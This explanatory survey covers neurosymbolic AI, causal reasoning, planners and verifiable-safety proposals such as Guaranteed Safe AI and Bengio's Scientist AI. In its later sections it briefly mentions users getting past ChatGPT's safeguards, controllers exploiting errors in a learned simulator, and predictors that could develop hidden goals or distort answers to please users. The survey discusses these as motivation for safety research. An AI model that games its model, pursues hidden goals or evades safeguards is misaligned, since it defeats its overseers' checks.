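Most of the ten elements that Marcus proposed in the 2017 debate belong under r in his formula, cognition = f(a, r, k, e). They are innate formats of representation, which a blank slate would lack. He took them from his own book *The Algebraic Mind* and from Elizabeth Spelke's research on infants:

- representations of objects
- structured, algebraic representations
- operations over variables
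- a distinction between a kind of thing and a particular example of it
- ways to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and individuals that persist over time
- ways to represent what an object can be used for
- continuity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, meaning that a thing stays the same when it moves
- a capacity to weigh costs against benefits

He later thought he should have included time.

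LeCun rejected all ten as requirements, although his own convolutional networks have one of them, translational invariance, built in. In 2022 he proposed a design for an autonomous agent. Marcus pointed out that it had six built-in modules and a hard-wired component that computed the agent's "discomfort", which is close to weighing costs. He asked why LeCun would build in so much but refuse to build in symbol manipulation.

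### Infants, and what machines need

Some of the evidence that people start with such machinery comes from Marcus's laboratory. In 1999 he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants about two minutes of made-up syllables that followed a pattern, such as ABB in "la ta ta". They then played strings of entirely new syllables, some of which followed the pattern and some of which broke it. Differences in how long the infants paid attention indicated that they could tell the two kinds apart. Because the syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on matching familiar sounds. Marcus concluded that they had learned something like a rule over variables, in which any syllable can stand for A and any other for B.

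The infants might have learned to do this from seven months of listening to speech, but Gervain and colleagues later found similar abilities in newborns. A more serious objection is that an infant can recognise ABB just by noticing that the second and third syllables are the same. A built-in repetition detector could do that without a broader ability to use algebraic rules.

Even if infants manipulate symbols, machines might not have to. Marcus himself called this an "open empirical question". When people object that symbols are biologically implausible, he replies that engineers use floating-point chips even though human brains contain none. But by the same reasoning, machines may be able to do without symbols even if brains use them.

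His argument from efficiency is stronger because it does not depend on how brains work. A learner that starts with the right assumptions has fewer possibilities to consider. LeCun's early experiments with handwritten digits supported this, as networks with built-in convolution were more accurate than simpler ones without it. The later success of image networks that lack most of this structure suggests that its benefit can depend heavily on the amount of data.

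### Structure without logic

Other researchers wanted to give learners a better start without committing to logic. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed that machines should have an intuitive physics and an intuitive psychology. Such a machine would expect solid objects to persist and move along continuous paths, and would expect people to have goals and act on them. It could explain what it observes instead of only finding patterns, so it should need fewer examples. Marcus noted that Lake and his co-authors deliberately avoided saying that these abilities must be innate. A machine might acquire them in an earlier stage of training, which would also satisfy a supporter of the learning claim.

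Peter Battaglia and colleagues built structure into the network itself. Their paper *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) examines assumptions that constrain how a learner relates one thing to another. Convolution, for instance, builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related. They proposed a more flexible design, the graph network, in which the designer specifies a set of things and the links between them.

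Suppose springs connect some balls, and the task is to predict where each ball will go. Each ball has a vector v holding its position and speed, and each spring has a vector e holding its stiffness. In simplified form, the network computes

e′ = φ(e, v₁, v₂)

v′ = ψ(v, sum of e′ over the ball's springs)

A small network φ computes the effect of each spring from the two balls that the spring joins, and another, ψ, updates each ball from the total effect of its springs. Training sets the weights of both. Because every spring uses the same φ and every ball the same ψ, a network trained on three balls can also run on ten, although only a test can show whether its predictions are good. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the aim as combinatorial generalisation, which means building new inferences and predictions from known elements. A person or another system must still specify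 which balls exist and which springs join them, because a camera does not supply that information.

### From a picture to an answer

The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner takes the picture itself as input. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) tested it mainly on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated pictures of simple solids with questions such as "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?"

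A neural network first finds the objects in the picture and draws a box around each. Another turns the contents of each box into a vector. Learned functions then extract separate vectors for colour, shape and other attributes. Words such as "cube" have learned vectors too, and the system compares the two:

P(cube) = σ( (s − γ) / τ )

Here s is the similarity between the object's shape vector and the vector for "cube", γ and τ are constants, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. If γ were 0.2 and τ were 0.1, a similarity of 0.5 would give a probability of 0.95, and a similarity of 0 would give 0.12.

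A third network translates the question into a program:

Query(Color, Filter(Cube, Relate(Right, Filter(Red matte object, Scene))))

The program runs from the inside out. Handwritten code takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red matte one, finds what is to its right, keeps the cubes and reports the colour. At each step it stores the probability that each object belongs to the current set. To filter a set, it takes the smaller of two probabilities: that the object was already in the set, and that it fits the new description. With invented numbers for a scene of three objects, the steps might go like this:

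| Step | Red matte ball | Blue cube, to its right | Green cube, to its left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keep the red matte object | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Find what is to its right | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Keep the cubes | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The answer is therefore blue. Because the steps use probabilities instead of yes or no, a small change in the visual networks' weights slightly changes the answer's probability, so gradient descent can train those networks through the symbolic program using only questions and their answers. The choice of program can't change gradually, so Mao and colleagues trained the translator partly by trial and error, rewarding programs that gave the right answer. They began with easy questions about a few objects and found that training failed without this ordering.

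They compared the system with MAC, which is a neural network without an explicit program, and with TbD, which runs a program made of neural modules. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| System | With all training images | With 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 98.9 | 67.3 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 54.2 |
| Concept Learner | 99.2 | 98.9 |

According to Mao and colleagues, the system needed fewer training examples because people had programmed how to carry out each operation, so it did not have to learn this itself.

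In another test, Mao and colleagues trained the visual part on scenes of fewer than six objects and on simple questions, then tried larger scenes and harder questions. The Concept Learner scored 98.8%, compared with 91.9% for TbD. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), a later account of this research, also stresses the contrast. But the translator had been trained on the full dataset, including the harder questions. The test therefore shows that the system could process images and compute answers in unfamiliar cases, but not that it could learn to translate longer questions from short ones.

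People supplied more of the Concept Learner than its name suggests. They wrote the thirteen operations, the code that runs them and the rules for spotting words such as "red", and the object detector was trained on 4,000 pictures with the boxes already marked. The operations also fitted the CLEVR test unusually well, because its questions had been generated from programs of this kind. On real photographs, with questions written by people, the Concept Learner did only about as well as MAC and a simpler network. The experiment is good evidence that symbols reduce the data needed when designers know the structure of a task, but for most tasks people face, nobody can write that structure down so completely.

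### What counts as neurosymbolic

The Concept Learner is neurosymbolic by any definition, but the term also covers much looser combinations. The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a classification of such systems in a 2020 award lecture. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists five categories in it, and Arizona State University's *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies* (2022) lists six. In one, a network turns pixels into symbols for a reasoning program, as in the Concept Learner. In another, a symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine, as AlphaGo does when its search uses a network to evaluate a position. A third category requires only that the inputs and outputs be symbols, so all the processing in between can be neural.

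An ordinary chatbot with no tools belongs to this last category because it takes in words and produces words. Hinton, the best-known opponent of hybrids, described the mind to Ford in a way that also fits the category, with symbols outside and big vectors in between. Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues have since extended the classification and mapped modern generative AI onto it. Kautz now works on giving language models formal reasoning tools, according to the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*.

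By Marcus's stricter test, a system must bind variables and perform operations over them. Using symbols is not enough, because he regards them as mere encodings that every current system uses. Someone who says that neurosymbolic AI has succeeded may therefore mean only that language models work, that Marcus was right, or something in between.

### Bengio's reply

Marcus debated Bengio in Montreal in December 2019. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reported that they found common ground on hybrid systems and differed over terminology and history. Marcus later recalled that Bengio had explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation. The two accounts are compatible, because Bengio wanted systems to have the capabilities that symbols provide without using classical symbol manipulation.

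Bengio thought that neural networks could learn slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call System 2 thinking, as well as quick recognition. In an exchange after the debate, he bet that variants of deep learning could achieve "symbolic-like computation" by very different means from those of classical AI. He expected such networks to handle uncertainty and avoid the computationally intensive searches of classical reasoning programs, but also to share some human weaknesses, such as losing track after a few levels of nesting. During the debate he had even talked about letting networks pass variables by name, a standard technique in some programming languages.

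Bengio and Marcus also disagreed about how much to build in. Bengio accepted convolution because it takes only "three lines of code", but he was wary of assumptions that would take many more bits to specify. Marcus replied that more than 90% of human genes are active in brain development. That figure shows that many genes are involved, but not that they encode anything like objects or variables. He argued more convincingly that computers have gigabytes of memory to spare, so designers should look for the assumptions that help learning most rather than use as few as possible.

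High scores alone could not settle Bengio's bet. If a network succeeded, Marcus wanted researchers to look inside it for parts that correspond to variables, bindings and operations. He would count their presence as a victory for both neural networks and symbols, and their absence as a defeat for symbol manipulation.

### From the 2020 programme to 2026

In 2020 Marcus proposed four steps towards "robust" AI, which would reliably apply what it knows to a wide range of problems. He considered this a more modest goal than general AI. The steps were to build hybrid architectures, give them large amounts of abstract and often causal knowledge, develop ways of reasoning with that knowledge, and have the systems build "cognitive models", records of who and what is in a situation and how it changes.

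Marcus, Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue had written down general truths about containers and space, such as the fact that two separate objects cannot overlap. In Marcus's example, a robot might use these truths to infer that water can leave a lidded tea kettle only through the spout, even if the kettle has an unfamiliar shape. But Marcus knew of no system that could learn such axioms. The programme therefore depended on finding a way to acquire abstract knowledge without writing it out by hand, a problem that had already held back Cyc.

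He said the paper's strongest and most central claim was that without detailed, structured models of the world to reason over, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2". Language models have since become able to keep track of the laundry and the frogs. Either they formed suitable world models during training or they did not need them, but people did not have to add world models by hand to fix these particular failures.

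In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs, and say that large models continue to have difficulty with reliable symbolic reasoning. They call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church" and "the most promising path" to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, especially where people need explanations and trustworthy answers. This is a weaker claim than Marcus's 2020 conjecture that hybrids were a prerequisite for arriving safely at robust intelligence, and it is easier to defend now that language models can do so much.

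### The ten limits in late 2026

Current language models can learn a new concept, such as "schmister", from reading a one-sentence definition once, and can apply it without any change to their weights. Deep learning still needs a lot of data, however, because the models acquire this ability by training on an enormous amount of text.

Two of the limits no longer describe leading language models well. These models make open-ended inferences, including those needed for unfamiliar olympiad problems, and they handle hierarchy well enough to write long programs with nested instructions. Supplying prior knowledge has also become easier, because anyone can give a model a manual or a set of rules as ordinary text, though the model may not follow them every time.

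How well learning transfers depends on the kind of task. A single language model can translate, program and answer questions about law, whereas DeepMind's Atari system of 2015 had to learn each game separately. Models that learn from images can still be fragile, as LeWorldModel was when researchers changed a background colour. Because LeWorldModel is a small research model, this result shows that the problem persists but not how badly it affects the largest systems. In 2018 Marcus suggested testing AI with a robot that could put up a tent or assemble furniture from instructions, and eight years later there is still no general household robot.

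Models of the physical world still seem weak at causation, judging by their low scores on the What-If World test. Language models also still partly assume a stable world, because they stop learning once people start using them, as Sutton complained. Harnesses that look up new facts and keep notes reduce this problem, but they do not update what the network itself has learned.

The most persistent limits concern trust, transparency and engineering. Developers still cannot predict whether a larger model will apply a particular rule reliably. Belle and Marcus expect hybrids to help most in these three areas, though adding symbols solves only part of the problem. Anyone can read the Concept Learner's program and see that it looked for a red object, but a neural network identified which object was red, and that network is as hard to inspect as any other.

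## The view that general intelligence needs explicit causal models and solvers

One of the ten limits Marcus listed was that deep learning does not separate causes from correlations. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gave a mathematical reason why more data of the same kind would not solve this problem. He sorted questions about the world into three levels and argued that data from one level are not enough to answer questions at a higher one.

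### Seeing, doing and imagining

Association, the lowest level, concerns what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. A shop may find from its records that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss too. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we have observed x.

The next level up, intervention, concerns what happens if somebody acts. A shopkeeper might ask what will happen to sales if the price doubles. The shopkeeper cannot be sure from past sales at high prices, because the price may have been high for a reason, such as a shortage, that also changed how customers behaved. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when somebody sets x instead of just observing it.

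Counterfactuals, at the top, concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, for example whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Even a controlled experiment cannot test this directly, because nobody can go back and withhold the drug from a person who took it.

Pearl placed deep learning on the level of association, alongside textbook curve-fitting. He knew this surprised researchers, but thought that a system stays on that level as long as it only optimises some property of the data it has observed, however sophisticated the training objective is.

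### The same records with opposite answers

In a well-known example from hospital data, doctors gave 350 kidney stone patients treatment A and another 350 treatment B, and recorded how many treatments succeeded.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

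Treatment A did better than treatment B on both small and large stones, but worse overall. This is possible because three quarters of the patients who got A had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with under a quarter of those who got B.

The question for a hospital is what would happen if it gave everyone A, or everyone B. Pearl gives a formula for this, which takes the success rate for each size of stone and weights it by how common that size is among all patients:

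P(success | do(A)) = P(success | A, small) · P(small) + P(success | A, large) · P(large)

Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%), so

A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83

B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78

The two percentages have changed places, and the hospital should prefer A.

But the calculation is right only under certain causal assumptions. Stone size must affect both the choice of treatment and the chance of success, the treatment must not affect the recorded size, and nothing else may affect both treatment and success. If doctors also tended to give A to younger patients, who recover better anyway, the adjusted figures would overstate A's benefit.

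Suppose the same numbers came from a trial of two drugs, with patients assigned by coin toss. The first row holds patients whose blood pressure fell after treatment, and the second row holds the rest. Drug B lowered blood pressure in 270 of 350 patients and drug A in only 87. Lowering blood pressure is part of how B works, so adjusting for it would remove most of B's benefit from the comparison. The overall figures are therefore the right ones to use, and B is better.

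The counts are identical in the two stories, so we cannot tell from them alone which treatment to choose, even with a million more patients. Pearl makes the same point about his formula. With these three variables, the data can neither support nor refute the assumptions, and the answer depends entirely on them.

The kidney figures also show why trial results alone can't settle counterfactual questions. Suppose we knew that A cures 83% of patients and B cures 78%, and a patient for whom B failed asks whether A would have worked. If A would have cured everyone B cured, its extra 5 percentage points come from the 22% of patients whom B failed, so A would have cured about a quarter of them. If A and B tend to work on different people, A might have cured all of them. Both possibilities fit the trial results, and only knowledge of how the treatments work can narrow the range.

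### What the three levels rule out

Pearl concluded from this that human-level AI needs models as well as data. The mathematics behind the levels is sound. It limits what can be inferred from a given kind of data, but it does not require a person to write the model.

Pearl notes that a child learns the effects of interventions by playing with things. A program that learns by trial and error does the same. The Q-learning robot in the maze chose its own moves, so its experience belonged to the level of intervention even though it never built a model. Without a model, however, it could not predict the effect of a change it had not tried.

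Text is harder to classify because a language model only observes its training text, but people wrote that text, and much of it reports experiments or states what causes what. A model can learn from a medical textbook that doctors choose treatments according to the size of the stone. In 2018 Pearl wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer a question about an unfamiliar intervention, such as banning cigarettes. The three levels allow a machine to answer such a question if its training text contains the causal knowledge that the hospital table lacks, but they imply that this knowledge must have come from something other than passive records of events.

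### Fitting a function and describing a mechanism

Adnan Darwiche, a colleague of Pearl's in Los Angeles, had made a related case six months earlier in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017). He compared two ways of building a program that finds the dog and the hat in a photograph. The first represents knowledge about dogs and hats and reasons with it. The second fits a function from pixels to labels, much as students fit a curve to measurements in a physics laboratory.

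He illustrated the difference with a device in which blowing air into a balloon raises a lever. After recording many pairs of air volume and lever height, we can fit a curve that predicts the height well. But the curve contains nothing about rubber or pressure, so unlike a description of the mechanism, it will not help us explain its shape or work out what happens if somebody pinches the balloon.

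An engineer might propose adding pinching as another input, with more data to match. Darwiche answers with a comparison from Pearl's *The Book of Why* between a map and a list of turns. The list stops working when a road on the route is closed. One map covers every combination of closures, but each combination would need its own list, and 30 roads that can each be open or closed have more than a billion combinations.

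This is a good argument against any system that works like a store of prepared answers. Its implications are less clear for a language model that writes out intermediate steps, because such a model may run its network thousands of times before it answers. Darwiche used "function" to mean something that can be evaluated quickly and without reasoning, which describes a single run of the network much better than the whole process.

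He accepted that intelligent behaviour, like all behaviour, can be described as a function, but thought it mattered whether the function for a given ability is compact enough to store and simple enough to learn from the data we can collect. He thought the successes of deep learning had revealed more about the tasks than about the networks. He found it remarkable that objects could be recognised without explicit knowledge of them, but noted that eagles also see well and that cats navigate better than self-driving cars. When people objected that no animal plays Go, he replied that AlphaGo combined neural networks with search and other older techniques. Nobody knew whether a single function fitted to examples could play as well, and he left that question open.

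Some of Darwiche's arguments are weaker now than they were in 2017. He thought that looser standards explained part of deep learning's recent success. Early machine translation researchers measured how far a system was from perfect, whereas a person reading a foreign web page in 2017 was happy with the gist. He also doubted that deep learning could match a competent pupil on a middle-school science test. Language models now solve unfamiliar olympiad problems, so lower standards can no longer explain much of their success.

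His concern about "why" questions has held up better. If a program recommends surgery, or a self-driving car kills someone, patients, doctors and courts need to know why. A language model can write an explanation of its answer, but that explanation may not describe how the network arrived at it.

### How a planner guides itself

Geffner discussed the same contrast in 2018 but emphasized solvers. A solver must accept any problem written in its format. A planning program that stacks blocks, for example, must also be able to route parcels, without being given advice about either task.

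This generality takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of variables. A planner therefore has to work out for itself which moves look promising. An old way to do this is to solve an easier version of the problem and use the answer as a hint. In the most useful simplification, called the monotonic relaxation, anything that becomes true stays true.

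Suppose three rooms stand in a row, and a robot in room 2 has to fetch a parcel from room 1 and put it down in room 2. The real plan takes four actions: walk to room 1, pick up the parcel, walk back, and put it down. In the relaxed problem, a robot that has walked to room 1 counts as being in both rooms, so it can skip the walk back and finish in three actions.

That answer is wrong, but it helps the planner compare first moves. The relaxed problem takes three more actions if the robot first walks to room 1 and four if it walks the wrong way, to room 3, so the planner tries room 1 first. Because nothing is undone in the relaxed problem, a computer can join plans for its separate goals and solve it quickly even when the real problem is large. The planner builds the relaxed version mechanically from the description, so it needs no training on parcels or rooms.

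### A planner that matched a trained network

IW(1), another planner that Geffner describes, uses an even simpler shortcut. It explores states in order of their distance from the start, but keeps a state only if some fact is true in it that was not true in any earlier state.

If a robot starts in the corner of a 10-by-10 grid, with its row and column as the only features, an ordinary search may visit all 100 squares. IW(1) keeps a square only if its row or column is new, so it keeps the 19 squares along the two walls that meet at the corner. It discards the square diagonally next to the corner because that row and column have both come up already. IW(1) can therefore find the shortest way to row 5 or to column 5, but not to the square where they cross. Reaching that square requires IW(2), which looks for new pairs of facts. Most standard test problems for planners need no more than IW(2)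 when the goal is a single fact.

Researchers tried IW(1) on Atari games. One version read the console's memory, which has 128 bytes with 256 possible values each, so it had 32,768 possible facts to check for novelty. Another version read the screen. Geffner reports that IW(1) played about as well as DQN, the deep reinforcement learning system that DeepMind published in 2015. DQN reacted immediately after a great deal of training, while IW(1) needed no training but, in one version, searched for about half a second before each move.

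IW(1) had an advantage over DQN because it could try out moves in the game's own simulator before choosing one, which amounts to having a perfect model of the game. DQN had to learn from playing. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a simple search can replace a lot of training when someone supplies an accurate model, but it does not show how to get such a model for anything other than a video game.

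### Fast and slow thinking

Geffner compared trained networks to fast, automatic System 1 thinking, and solvers to the slow, deliberate System 2 thinking that Bengio hoped networks could learn. He argued that each depends on the other. Deliberate reasoning takes too much computation without intuitions about where to look, and the planner's relaxed problem supplies something like those intuitions. Intuition, in turn, is unreliable on problems unlike any seen before.

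The parallel is suggestive, but a resemblance between two lists of adjectives does not show how a machine has to work. Geffner's technical reasons are stronger. He wrote that learners need experience with related problems, while solvers can start on a new problem without any. He also pointed out that a neural network took inputs of a fixed size. That is fine for Go, where the board is always the same size, but it prevents a network from learning to handle towers with any number of blocks. This restriction has weakened since 2018, because language models accept texts of very different lengths and can write down intermediate results.

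He concluded that robust and general AI needs learners and solvers tightly integrated, not solvers in place of learners. His best example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Its network picks out promising moves for a search to explore, the search finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network then trains on those. The network thus learns to imitate a planner, the search, which improves as the network does.

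Solvers can also produce rules that generalize, which is close to what learners aim for. Geffner describes a planner that had to find a green block whose position it did not know. From one arrangement of blocks, it derived a small set of rules: move along the table, and on meeting a block that is not green, go up the tower and back down. The rules work for any number of blocks in any arrangement. A network would have needed training data covering many arrangements to learn them. However, the planner started with a description in which "block", "green" and "table" were already separate facts.

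### Who supplies the model and its vocabulary

The main difficulty with this approach is that it relies on people to decide what the model represents. In the kidney example, people already knew that stone size mattered and had recorded it for every patient. In the planning examples, people chose the rooms, the parcels and the possible actions. Cyc had already shown how much labour it takes to write down knowledge on a large scale. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains what causal reasoning can do "once provided with a causal model", but lists causal representation learning, the discovery of suitable variables from raw data, as an open problem. Geffner asked how a program could learn from an Atari screen that there are objects that move and collide, and did not claim to know whether that should come from learning, prior knowledge or both.

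One reply is that data can at least rule out some models. Suppose we record rain, sprinkler use and wet grass, and someone turns the sprinkler on at random times. Rain and sprinkler use are unrelated across all days, but related on days when the grass is wet, because if it did not rain, the sprinkler must have been on. A chain in which rain caused wet grass and wet grass caused the sprinkler to start would produce the opposite pattern. A program can search for such patterns and discard models that do not fit. Pearl considers this one of the achievements of causal research, but says it works only under mild assumptions and in certain circumstances. It fails on the kidney figures, where every variable is connected to every other, and it still requires someone to specify the variables.

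A better reply is that a model is often much smaller than the skill it supports. The rules of Go fit on a page, while a network that plays Go well needs a huge number of weights. If the same is true of the world, finding the model should take less data than learning every answer separately. This argument is persuasive for games, whose rules people invented, and for physics, where a few equations cover a very wide range of cases. It is less persuasive for a kitchen or an economy, because nobody has found a short set of rules for either.

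Language models can now write models for planners to use, and theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a causal or predictive model of its surroundings. Both developments support the case for models but weaken the claim that people must supply them. If a network can learn or write the model it needs, a supporter of the learning claim could accept nearly everything Pearl, Darwiche and Geffner said about why models matter.

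People would still have a reason to want an explicit model, because they can check it. Since 2024, several researchers have centred proposals for safe AI on this ability to check the model.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Developers mostly judge whether an AI system is safe by testing it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that there is none. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper proposed that a system should instead come with a quantitative guarantee, built from three components.

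The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not. Without a world model, a proof could cover only the system's outputs, not their effects.

How hard it is to write the specification and world model depends heavily on the task. For an AI system that translates programs between computer languages, the new program must do the same as the old one and have no security holes of certain kinds. The world model only has to cover the program's inputs and what an attacker can do. A machine that synthesises DNA must refuse sequences that could help make a pathogen, so its world model has to relate molecular structure to disease. The specification for a household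 robot includes that no human comes to harm, but "harm" has no agreed definition.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of making each component. For world models, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, so a network like LeWorldModel would presumably rank low. A causal model that experts have fully audited ranks higher. For verifiers, the scale runs from informal testing to a proof short enough for people to read. They also accept longer proofs, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that no human could follow, and nobody needs to understand the AI system itself.

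A guarantee of this kind can be no better than the world model, as one of their own calculations makes clear. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the guarantee is only about 37%. For it to exceed 99.9% over the same number of steps, the model must err at most about once in a million steps.

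It is doubtful whether anyone can build such a model of the real world, and the arguments that LeCun and Sutton made against hand-built models apply here too. Even the proposal's supporters call it dubious to presuppose a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to general AI. They would instead have the model list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and require the proof to hold in every case. This is cautious, but it may severely limit what a robot is allowed to do, because the robot must be safe whatever the people around it do.

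Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the safety guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible if the danger is real. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit, so that others can challenge them.

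The last answer is the strongest, because it holds even if no model is ever complete. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker than it looks, because a model can be accurate enough to plan one way of causing harm without covering every way harm could come about, as a proof of safety requires.

The proposal is still a research agenda, and no general-purpose AI system in 2026 has a guarantee of this kind. The verifier has probably become more realistic since 2024, because AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer can check. But a proof cannot correct errors in the world model. Narrower applications look more attainable, such as software without certain kinds of bug and machines that provably refuse a login without the right credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues argued that these would be worth having even if the ambitious versions failed.

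### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, has since developed his own version, in which a machine learns the model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate causal theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. Both would be neural networks, but the theories would be statements in ordinary or formal language, which people could read.

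The system never settles on one theory. It averages over all the plausible ones:

P(harm) = sum over theories of P(harm | theory) · P(theory | data)

Two theories may explain the data equally well but disagree about the danger of a proposed action, with one putting the probability of harm at 0.1% and the other at 20%. Ordinary training might lead a network to adopt either theory, and if it adopted the first, it would estimate the risk at 0.1%. A system that averaged the two theories would estimate it at about 10%, and would block the action if the limit were 1%.

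Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI in this way as a guardrail for other AI systems that do act. It would also address the problem that Ha and Schmidhuber met in Doom, where controllers exploited errors in the learned simulation. Bengio and colleagues call such errors "false treasures", and expect a model that tracks its own uncertainty to be harder to exploit.

The design partly addresses the problem of vocabulary. Its variables are statements that are either true or false, and human language provides an unlimited supply of them. This approach suits questions about medicine or policy better than the movements of a robot's hand, which few people have tried to put into words. The design also puts Bengio somewhere between the two sides of his 2019 debate with Marcus, because people fix the format of the knowledge, including its separation into causes and effects, and training provides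 the content.

A second paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proposes converting ordinary training text into records of who claimed what, and when. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the text, the system should conclude only that somebody wrote it, not that it is true. The system separately assigns a probability to the claim itself. Training must also never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, because rewards for pleasing users or steering events could teach the network to distort its answers.

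They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous despite its own guardrail. Intuitively, a harmful scheme would need many wrong answers that fit together. If the guardrail checked each step of a 20-step plan, and the predictor had an independent one in ten chance of wrongly approving each step, the chance of approving all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. Errors that share a cause could be far more common, and the most worrying such cause would be a hidden goal. The rule against rewarding consequences is meant to ensure that training never pushes the network towards such a goal, and much of the argument depends on whether that works in practice.

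Bengio and colleagues make clear that the proof does not cover honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, or people who use an honest predictor to do harm. It measures safety against the best conclusions one could draw from the available data, not against the truth. So if the data contain no evidence that a chemical is poisonous, the guardrail may let it through even though the proof holds.

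No one has shown that the approach works on a large scale. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in narrow fields, and that learned world models had generally done worse than models supplied in advance. They were willing to start smaller, and planned to build a first guardrail by retraining an existing language model.

Governments have nevertheless backed the idea. Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support it in February 2026, when LawZero hoped to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada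 and Germany. Some of that money will have to fund basic invention, because in July 2026 the step that turns raw text into records of who claimed what, on which the argument for honesty depends, was still a list of requirements without a finished algorithm.

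## Can trained networks apply rules beyond their training examples?

Marcus, Darwiche and Geffner all doubted that trained networks could solve problems unlike their training examples. This was Marcus's main reason to look beyond deep learning. His simplest evidence was his 1997 finding that small networks trained to copy even numbers could not copy odd ones.

### Why the last digit never switched on

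The networks received a number in binary and had to output the same number. Each digit had its own input and output units, which were on for 1 and off for 0. Marcus trained the networks only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. They copied even numbers correctly, including some he had left out of the training, but when he gave them 15 (1111), they answered 14 (1110).

Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, traced the failure to the way backpropagation changes weights. In simplified form,

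change in weight = −η · δ · x

Here x is the activity of the unit the weight comes from, δ measures the error due to the unit the weight leads to, and η sets the step size. The last input unit is off for every even number, so x is 0 and the weight change is 0. The weights leading out of that unit keep the arbitrary values they had before training.

In training, the right answer for the last output unit is always 0, so every correction pushes it towards staying off. The other three output units learn to match their inputs, but nothing they learn carries over to the last one, because the size of each correction depends only on a unit's own error. Given 1111, the network therefore turns on the first three output units and leaves the last one off, producing 1110, or 14.

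Adding hidden units or layers did not help, because each output unit still had to learn its own connections from the hidden units. Earlier training on the last digit did not help either. Marcus trained one network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1, and then to copy the even ones, but it still could not copy 1111.

The network's answer is mathematically defensible, since the last digit was never 1 in the training data. People nearly always answer 1111, because they assume that the same rule applies to every digit. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) showed that a network succeeds if its designer builds in that assumption. They used convolution, which applies the same weights at each position, so what the network learned about copying the other digits also applied to the last. The average squared error on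 odd numbers fell from 0.99 to 0.00003.

The researchers found the same pattern in a test of language. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. A network that identified 86% of contradictions identified only 78% when they swapped the two sentences. A version designed to treat both orders alike scored about 85% in either order. Both experiments support building structure into networks, although the structures they tested were not symbol manipulation.

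Whether a network can apply a rule to new inputs also depends on how those inputs are encoded. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) proves that when each letter has its own input unit, many learners, including deep networks trained by backpropagation, cannot learn from pairs of other letters that YY matches and YZ does not. Some generalisation becomes possible if letters share units.

### Twenty thousand commands

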